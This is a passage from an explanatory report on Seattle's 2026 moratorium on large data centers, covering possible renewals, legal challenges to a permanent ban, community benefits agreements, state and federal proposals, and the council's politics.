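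Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group, backs the three-year pause for similar reasons. In the group's appeal, *Take Action*, McNealy (2026) wrote that AI data centers were using up the state's water and jeopardizing its clean energy goals. Washington AI Resistance, which organized the October protests, also blames data centers and AI for lost jobs, social instability and the concentration of wealth in its petition to legislators, *Washington State Needs a Data Center Moratorium!* Pausing construction in one state would do little about those problems, since people in Washington would keep using AI that runs elsewhere.

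Environmental groups have different priorities. The Sierra Club, Climate Solutions, Washington Conservation Action and the Northwest Energy Coalition sponsored the Seattle rally where Ferguson presented his plan. Front and Centered also sponsored the rally, but it wants the moratorium as well. Its political manager, Guillermo Rogel Jr., said the state needed both stronger regulations and a pause.

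Some campaigners suspect that Governor Ferguson is too close to the industry. Action Network's *Governor, Stand with Washington Communities against Big Tech*, a page with a form letter to him, cites "friends in Olympia" who say Amazon has been in urgent talks with him about data centers. This is hearsay, but it is close to what Ferguson himself has said about operators engaging with the state. Such talks would be normal before a major bill and wouldn't show that he has promised Amazon anything.

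Ferguson has promised strong rules in the coming session but has not endorsed a moratorium. Hunt spoke of "bringing investment to our state to strengthen our grid", which assumes that companies will keep building. In response to the November proposals, the Data Center Coalition said that data centers are essential infrastructure with substantial economic benefits. It objects even to ending the tax break, so it would surely oppose a three-year halt.

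A statewide pause would solve Seattle's problem with Tukwila, because it would apply on both sides of the city limits. It would have a much larger effect elsewhere. MRSC cites a July inventory of 29 large data centers operating in Washington and 10 more planned. If the legislature passed the pause in 2027, it would last until about 2030.

But a statewide pause would only move the boundary from Tukwila to Oregon and Idaho, which draw on the same regional grid. Unless the bill dealt with pending applications, developers would also have months to file before it took effect, as two did in Seattle.

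### How many other places have paused data centers?

Totals for local moratoriums vary because people count different things. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, counted more than 54 in the spring, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. By June, the database cited by The Seattle Times listed more than 70 cities and counties with bans or pauses. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a working paper, found 222 communities with moratoriums in 30 states by April, but it also includes moratoriums on solar, wind and battery projects, so that figure is too high for data centers alone.

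The June figure of 70 is certainly out of date, though no newer national total seems to be available. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. At about that time, Montgomery County, Maryland, a suburb of Washington, D.C., approved an 18-month pause on large data centers (S&P Global, 2026). Dozens of communities then approved new limits in the November elections.

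Seattle wrote its moratorium more carefully than most places. *Moratorium Nation* examined 348 moratorium texts in detail and found that 59% don't define the use they restrict, 77% have no exemptions, and fewer than a quarter include the kind of findings courts expect. Seattle's ordinance defines the restricted use, has exemptions, and includes findings, though it leaves "capacity" undefined. A developer would probably find another city's moratorium easier to challenge in court.

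State governments have been more hesitant. Maine came close to adopting the country's first statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, LD 307, on 24 April. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she wanted an exception for a $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town that she said "needs those jobs," but did not oppose the idea of a moratorium. At the same time, she signed a law excluding data centers from some state business tax incentives and announced a council to study data centers.

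New York has since adopted a statewide moratorium, apparently the first in the country. Aton reported in August that governors and legislators elsewhere were reluctant to copy it. At least 12 states had considered moratorium bills that year.

Many states prefer to make data centers cover their electricity costs. A New Jersey bill would require those using more than 100 MW to pay at least 85% of the cost of their service for ten years. In June, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, directed regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need, according to CoStar's *Amazon's hometown set to become biggest city to ban data center development*. Ferguson, a Democrat, is asking for much the same thing, so this part of his plan has a better chance of bipartisan support than a moratorium does.

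### Could the federal government overrule Seattle?

In March, Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the House proposed a bill called the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would immediately stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that few people expect the bill to advance in either chamber. If it became law, companies could not avoid Seattle's limits by building in Tukwila or Oregon, though they could still build abroad.

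Congress could also pass a law that prevents cities from restricting data centers. AI Now Institute's *Key Considerations for Policymaking on Data Centers* explains that federal law overrides conflicting state and local laws, a principle called preemption. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a precedent. It lets cities decide where cell towers go but does not let them exclude wireless service altogether. A similar law for data centers would probably let Seattle regulate noise and location but not ban large data centers.

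As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to have overridden local data center moratoriums. Cities and states have traditionally controlled land use. To override the moratoriums, Congress would have to take that power from communities that have just voted to use it.

### Would local limits help China?

Some critics argue that when American cities and states restrict data centers, the United States loses ground to China in AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, the United States hosts about 74.5% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China hosts 14.1%. Supporters of moratoriums reply that uncontrolled growth also does harm, and that communities have a legitimate interest in making decisions about their own energy, money and environment before the construction boom overwhelms them.

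The critics' argument is much stronger against a national pause than against Seattle's. Suppose that China doubled its computing performance every year while the United States added none. China would catch up in

log₂(74.5 ÷ 14.1) ≈ 2.4 years.

This exaggerates the danger, because American companies could still finish projects under construction and put newer chips in existing buildings. But it shows that even a five-to-one lead might not last through a long national halt.

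Seattle's moratorium has almost no effect on that lead, because the five proposals were small by national standards and the companies can build elsewhere. If most of the country adopted similar limits, the companies would eventually run out of places to build, and the argument about China would be stronger.

The critics' two main objections partly conflict, though. If data centers move to another American city, Seattle's limits don't help China. If they don't move, the limits reduce demand for electricity, as many residents at the July hearing wanted.

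## Can the council extend the pause or ban large data centers for good?

The Seattle City Council can probably do either. State law doesn't limit how many times the council can renew the moratorium, although a court might object if the pause went on for years. Washington's courts have upheld complete local bans on other activities. But city departments are working on permanent rules that could let companies build some large data centers under strict conditions.

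The council can combine these three options. For example, it can renew the pause while it finishes the rules, or write rules that ban only the largest data centers.

### Renewing the moratorium

The moratorium expires in June 2027 unless the council renews it. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023) requires the city to hold a public hearing and make findings of fact before each six-month renewal.

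The council passed the moratorium before holding a hearing on it, but it wouldn't need to do that for a renewal, because the existing pause would still block applications while the public testified.

The findings for an extension may be harder to write. In June 2026 the council could truthfully find that the city needed time to study data centers, but a year later it would have to explain why the city needed more.

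Section 9 of the ordinance allows the council to renew the pause for "one or more six-month periods". The council's press release on the day of the vote mentioned only "an additional six months, if necessary", but the ordinance is the law, so the press release doesn't prevent a second renewal. MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for local officials, doesn't give a maximum number of renewals either.

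State law limits the length of a different kind of moratorium. Since 2009, a city that pauses development under the state's shoreline law can renew the pause only twice, for a total of 18 months, according to a bill report from the Washington State Legislature (2009). The pause can last longer if the state is reviewing the city's new shoreline rules at the time.

The shoreline law followed a court case about repeated renewals. Bainbridge Island, across Puget Sound from Seattle, had stopped accepting applications for docks and other shoreline construction and kept extending the pause for more than two years. In *Biggers v. City of Bainbridge Island* (2007), the state supreme court struck down the pause by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the city had no power to impose a shoreline moratorium at all. The fifth, Justice Tom Chambers, thought cities could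 adopt reasonable moratoriums but that Bainbridge Island had gone too far by repeatedly renewing its own. The Washington State Legislature then affirmed in *HB 1379* (2009) that local governments have the power to adopt shoreline moratoriums when they exercise it properly.

No Washington court appears to have set a maximum number of renewals under the law that Seattle used. But Chambers' opinion suggests that a judge could find a long series of renewals unreasonable, especially if the city had made little progress on its rules. The US Supreme Court was more lenient in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). It held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But it wrote that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

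Each renewal would add six months:

| Renewals | Moratorium ends | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| None | June 2027 | 12 months |
| One | December 2027 | 18 months |
| Two | June 2028 | 24 months |
| Three | December 2028 | 30 months |

Renewing the pause once looks fairly safe, particularly if the city has drafted rules during the first year. A renewal would also cover the weeks before any new state law takes effect. Other places have extended their pauses. CoStar reported in June that DeKalb County, near Atlanta, had extended its pause through 30 September.

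The deadline for renewing the moratorium depends on how many councilmembers support it. An ordinary Seattle ordinance needs five of the nine votes and takes effect about 30 days after the mayor signs it. An emergency ordinance takes effect immediately but needs seven votes. A bare majority would therefore have to pass the renewal by early May 2027. If it acted later, the moratorium would lapse until the renewal took effect, and a developer could file a complete building permit application in the meantime so that the old rules applied to its project.

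### The work plan in December 2026

The table lists the tasks in the work plan, along with the economic study that Mayor Katie Wilson called for in May.

| Task | Department | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy and rates | Seattle City Light | 1 July 2026 | Council adopted new terms in July |
| Water policy and rates | Seattle Public Utilities | 30 October 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
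| Zoning and development standards | Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI) | January 2027, for a council vote by March | Not yet due |
| Community benefits framework | Office of Sustainability and Environment | 1 February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Economic study | Several departments | None in the work plan | Apparently unpublished |

The council included no penalty for missing a deadline, and the moratorium would not end if a report were late. But a late report could hurt the city in court, because a judge who saw that departments had ignored the work plan might doubt that the city needed another six months.

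The economic study is the most relevant to a ban. According to the Seattle Mayor's Office (2026), it will consider where companies are most likely to put data centers if Seattle "permanently prohibits or restricts" them. If they would build in Tukwila, a ban could leave South Seattle's neighbors with the same noise and exhaust while the city gave up its control over the buildings. The council should have the study's findings before it votes on permanent rules, but the work plan doesn't include a date for them.

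The March date for the zoning vote looks optimistic. Washington cities normally have to notify the state's Department of Commerce 60 days before they adopt permanent development rules, although they can ask for a faster review. If SDCI finished its proposal on 29 January and the city gave notice that day, the 60 days would end on 30 March. The council would also have to hold a hearing, and the city would probably have to complete the kind of environmental review it skipped for the moratorium. The pause doesn't expire until June, so a delay of a few weeks wouldn't matter much, but a delay of a few months would force the council to either renew the moratorium or let developers apply under the old rules.

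The council can also end the moratorium early. If the permanent rules took effect in May, the council would have no reason to keep it until June.

### Spacing and size rules

The council asked SDCI to consider requiring a minimum distance between each new data center and the next one. That rule could prevent a cluster like the one in Tukwila's industrial park.

A spacing rule also limits the total number of data centers. If they are packed as tightly as the rule allows, each one takes up an area of

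0.87 × (minimum distance)².

The industrial area that includes SoDo covers about 5,000 acres, or 7.8 square miles. If large data centers had to be at least one mile apart, about nine would fit there. At half a mile apart, about 36 would fit. The real numbers would depend on the area's shape and which lots were for sale. Even so, a half-mile rule would hardly restrict anyone, since companies proposed only five large data centers in April.

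Spacing also has drawbacks, since it spreads data centers across more neighborhoods and would keep colocation companies from clustering downtown around the Westin Building.

That conflict may be one reason the council told SDCI to treat large data centers differently from small, medium, colocated and mixed-use ones. SDCI must also consider data centers already permitted in Seattle and the surrounding region. The council's new definition of a data center covers only those above 20 MVA, so the council would have to change it to regulate smaller ones.

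SDCI must also include design and green building standards and keep the rules consistent with state and federal law. Consistency with state law could be difficult because state lawmakers will still be working on their own data center bill in March.

### What does Resolution 32204 do?

The council passed Resolution 32204 on the same day as the moratorium. Unlike an ordinance, which is a law, a resolution states the council's position or asks someone to act. In its announcement, the council called the resolution a "strict policy framework", which makes it sound more binding than it is. According to the resolution's official title in tldrgov's *Parks and City Light Committee* (2026), the council was "requesting engagement and cooperation from the Executive", meaning the mayor and the departments that report to her.

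The resolution covers data centers' effects on the electrical grid, water, utility rates, land use, jobs and public health. It also calls on the Mayor's Office to coordinate policies, legislation and budget actions (Seattle City Light, 2026). The council could only request these steps, but Mayor Wilson had already promised several of them in May, so she has little reason to refuse.

Councilmember Bob Kettle's amendment may have more influence on the permanent rules. It expanded the study list and added a council statement that AI is driving demand for "hyperscale" facilities, GeekWire reported. That statement gives SDCI a reason to be strict with AI data centers and lenient with what Kettle calls traditional ones.

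It would be hard to turn his distinction into a zoning rule. An inspector can check a building's electrical capacity more easily than what its customers' computers are doing. Ownership is an even worse test, because Equinix, one of the companies behind the April proposals, runs colocation data centers. Exempting colocation regardless of size could therefore let in some of the projects that led to the moratorium.

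### Why do critics distrust community benefits agreements?

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises things like jobs, money or noise limits, usually in exchange for local support. The Office of Sustainability and Environment is leading the team that will write Seattle's framework for these agreements. The council listed some promises that would directly reduce harm, including maximum noise levels, heat and pollution monitoring, and limits on fossil fuels for backup power. It also suggested contributions to affordable housing, daycare, tree planting and district heating.

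The council wrote that the city could make some elements of the framework a condition of land use permits "where appropriate and consistent with the City's legal authority," although GeekWire described the framework as voluntary.

That legal authority is limited. Under a series of US Supreme Court decisions, a city that demands land or money in exchange for a building permit has to show that the demand is related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Washington law also restricts development fees. Seattle can easily require quiet fans, because the data center makes the noise. It would have more trouble requiring a large payment for daycare from a hyperscale data center with about 20 employees, because so small a staff would add little demand for daycare. The more general benefits will therefore probably stay voluntary.

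AI Now Institute strongly prefers legislation to voluntary deals, and its *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* gives two reasons to distrust such deals. Each agreement covers one project, so what residents win from one developer doesn't apply to the next. And a small group of residents can trade away the community's demands without everyone else's consent, which weakens the campaign against the data center.

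Enforcement is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, concludes that the enforcement provisions in most agreements and ordinances are theoretical so far. Water utilities and environmental advocates complained that without standardized reports from individual data centers, they couldn't check a company's actual water use against what it had promised when it got its permit. Seattle's council anticipated this complaint by asking for third-party verification of emissions and public disclosure of water and energy use. But if disclosure were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could decline.

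Supporters can point to Lancaster, Pennsylvania, which negotiated a public community benefits agreement for a data center project. In *Powering Progress*, the World Resources Institute says it believes this is the first such agreement. Three developers agreed to provide $20 million for sustainability and the local economy, use 100% clean energy, and accept strict water caps and noise limits. The city enforces the agreement itself, and the institute warns that enforcement therefore depends on local politicians' willingness to act.

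The institute also describes a way to address AI Now's objection to separate deals. A Detroit ordinance sets out a standard process for negotiating community benefits, so residents don't have to start organizing from scratch each time. Seattle could adopt a similar process and require every large data center to go through it.

Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* notes that there is little detailed federal regulation of data centers, so local governments can't rely on national standards. It makes sense for Seattle to set binding rules on noise, exhaust, water use and disclosure, and to negotiate only extras such as tree planting, so that residents have less to lose from a bad deal.

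### Would a permanent ban be legal?

Washington's constitution lets cities make local regulations that don't conflict with general state laws. Seattle's council could use that power to prohibit data centers above 20 MVA in every zone. The ban would have no end date, but a later council could repeal it with five votes.

A company that wanted to overturn a ban would probably argue, among other things, that a city can't completely prohibit something that state law allows. Washington's courts have rejected versions of this argument. In *Weden v. San Juan County* (1998), the state supreme court upheld a county's ban on jet skis, even though their owners had registered them with the state. In *Emerald Enterprises v. Clark County* (2018), the state court of appeals upheld a county's ban on cannabis shops, even though the state licenses such shops. Data center companies would have a weaker case than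 the cannabis shop did, because the state has offered them tax breaks but has never licensed them to operate.

They could also argue that a ban is so unreasonable that it violates their right to due process. Seattle won a case on this in 2019, when the state supreme court decided in *Yim v. City of Seattle* that laws regulating the use of property need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Under that test, the city would not have to show that it chose the best policy, or even that it had strong evidence, which helps because some of the harms residents fear from data centers are small or poorly measured. Concern about noise, diesel exhaust or the use of scarce industrial land would probably be enough.

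A landowner might instead demand compensation, arguing that the ban had "taken" the property. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government seizes land, and sometimes when a regulation restricts its use too heavily. If a regulation leaves land with no economic use at all, the owner almost always wins. Otherwise, courts weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the regulation. In a separate *Yim* decision in 2019, the state supreme court adopted the same approach for Washington's constitution.

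Under those tests, most landowners in SoDo would probably lose because they could still build a warehouse, a workshop or a data center of up to 20 MVA. A company would have the strongest claim if it had paid a high price for land before April 2026 to build a large data center but hadn't filed a complete application in time. Anyone who bought land after the council announced the moratorium would find it hard to argue that a ban was a surprise.

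Opponents could also challenge a ban under the state's Growth Management Act, which requires a city's development rules to be consistent with its comprehensive plan, the long-term plan for how the city will grow. They would have 60 days after the city publishes notice of the new rules to bring a challenge before the Growth Management Hearings Board, a state panel. A data center company could argue that a ban conflicts with the plan's economic goals. Seattle could reply that it was saving industrial land for businesses that employ more people per acre.

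The Growth Management Act also prevents cities from excluding "essential public facilities", such as airports, prisons and waste-handling plants. The law does not name data centers, and a private building full of AI servers doesn't much resemble the facilities it does name. But the Data Center Coalition already calls data centers essential infrastructure. If the industry persuaded the legislature to add them, Seattle would have to repeal any ban.

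A ban would probably survive these challenges under current law, although no Washington court appears to have ruled on a data center ban. The council could defend a ban more easily if it first finished the studies and documented why stricter standards would not be enough.

### Monterey Park's permanent ban

Voters in Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people near Los Angeles, overwhelmingly approved a permanent ban on data center development in early June 2026. The measure is believed to be the first successful ballot initiative of its kind in the country, according to CoStar.

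Seattle's voters probably can't ban large data centers through a citizens' initiative. In *1000 Friends of Washington v. McFarland* (2006), the state supreme court held that King County residents could not use a referendum to overturn land use rules that the county had adopted under the Growth Management Act, because the legislature had given the county's elected government the job of making those rules. Courts would probably apply the same reasoning to an initiative on data center zoning, so people who want a ban would have to persuade the council.

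This also makes a ban easier to undo. Seattle's council could reverse its own ban if the city needed tax revenue or a company offered better terms. By contrast, a city council in California generally can't repeal a voter-approved initiative without another public vote.

Monterey Park is a limited model in other ways too. It is small and mostly residential, so it gave up fewer potential sites than Seattle would. Its ban is too new to show whether the data centers went elsewhere or the city lost much revenue. Tacoma is a closer match in one respect, because it is subject to the same state law as Seattle. Its officials have concluded that the zoning code doesn't permit stand-alone data centers, but an official's interpretation is easier to change than an ordinance.

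### Who will decide?

Eight of the nine councilmembers who passed the moratorium are still in office. The ninth, Debora Juarez, held the North Seattle seat temporarily, and Nilu Jenks won it in November with 59% of the vote. Jenks took the oath of office on 1 December (Trumm, 2026, *Nilu Jenks Takes Seattle Council Seat, Boosting Progressive Bloc*).

Jenks' victory gives the council's progressives four seats, while centrists keep a majority with five. Trumm (2026), in *Nilu Jenks Wins Seattle Council Seat in Blowout*, expects this to make it easier for Mayor Wilson to pass legislation, partly because two centrists, Dan Strauss and Rob Saka, sometimes vote with the progressives.

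The change may matter less for data centers. Juarez was on the centrist side, but she wanted to go much further than a pause. Jenks has worked as a climate and pedestrian advocate, and both sponsors of the moratorium, Eddie Lin and Joy Hollingsworth, endorsed her (Barnett 2026, *PubliCola Questions*). She does not appear to have taken a public position on a permanent ban.

| Councilmember | Seat | Position on large data centers |
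|---|---|---|
| Eddie Lin | District 2 | Prohibit them unless they are sustainable and benefit everyone |
| Joy Hollingsworth | District 3 | Study the effects before making permanent decisions |
| Bob Kettle | District 7 | Distinguish them from "traditional" data centers |
| Alexis Mercedes Rinck | Citywide | Was exploring a moratorium by mid-April |
| Nilu Jenks | District 5 | No stated position found |
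| Rob Saka, Maritza Rivera, Dan Strauss, Dionne Foster | Districts 1, 4 and 6, and citywide | Voted for the moratorium; no stated position on a ban found |

No current council member has publicly committed to a ban. Lin comes closest, but his position would still let a company build if it met certain conditions. If those conditions were strict enough, they could have the same effect as a ban.

A ban or permanent rules would need five votes, so the four progressives, even if they all agreed, would have to win over at least one other member. Hollingsworth is an obvious candidate because she was a sponsor of the moratorium, although Capitol Hill Seattle Blog (2025) called her a centrist voice. An emergency renewal would need seven votes, three more than the progressives have. The council easily reached seven in June, but that vote was for a temporary pause and committed no member to a final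 position.

The zoning proposal will probably go first to the Land Use and Sustainability Committee, which Lin chairs. The Seattle City Council record lists Lin, Strauss, Foster, Hollingsworth and Rinck as members when the committee backed the moratorium in June. If the membership stays the same, progressives will have three of the five votes, and so more control over the first draft than over the final version.

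Wilson can veto an ordinance, and the council needs six votes to override her. She hasn't ruled out large data centers or endorsed a ban.

All seven district seats on the council are on the ballot in November 2027. If the council passes permanent rules on schedule, its members will have to defend them to voters a few months later. If it instead renews the moratorium once, the extension will expire in December 2027, after the election but before most of the winners take office.
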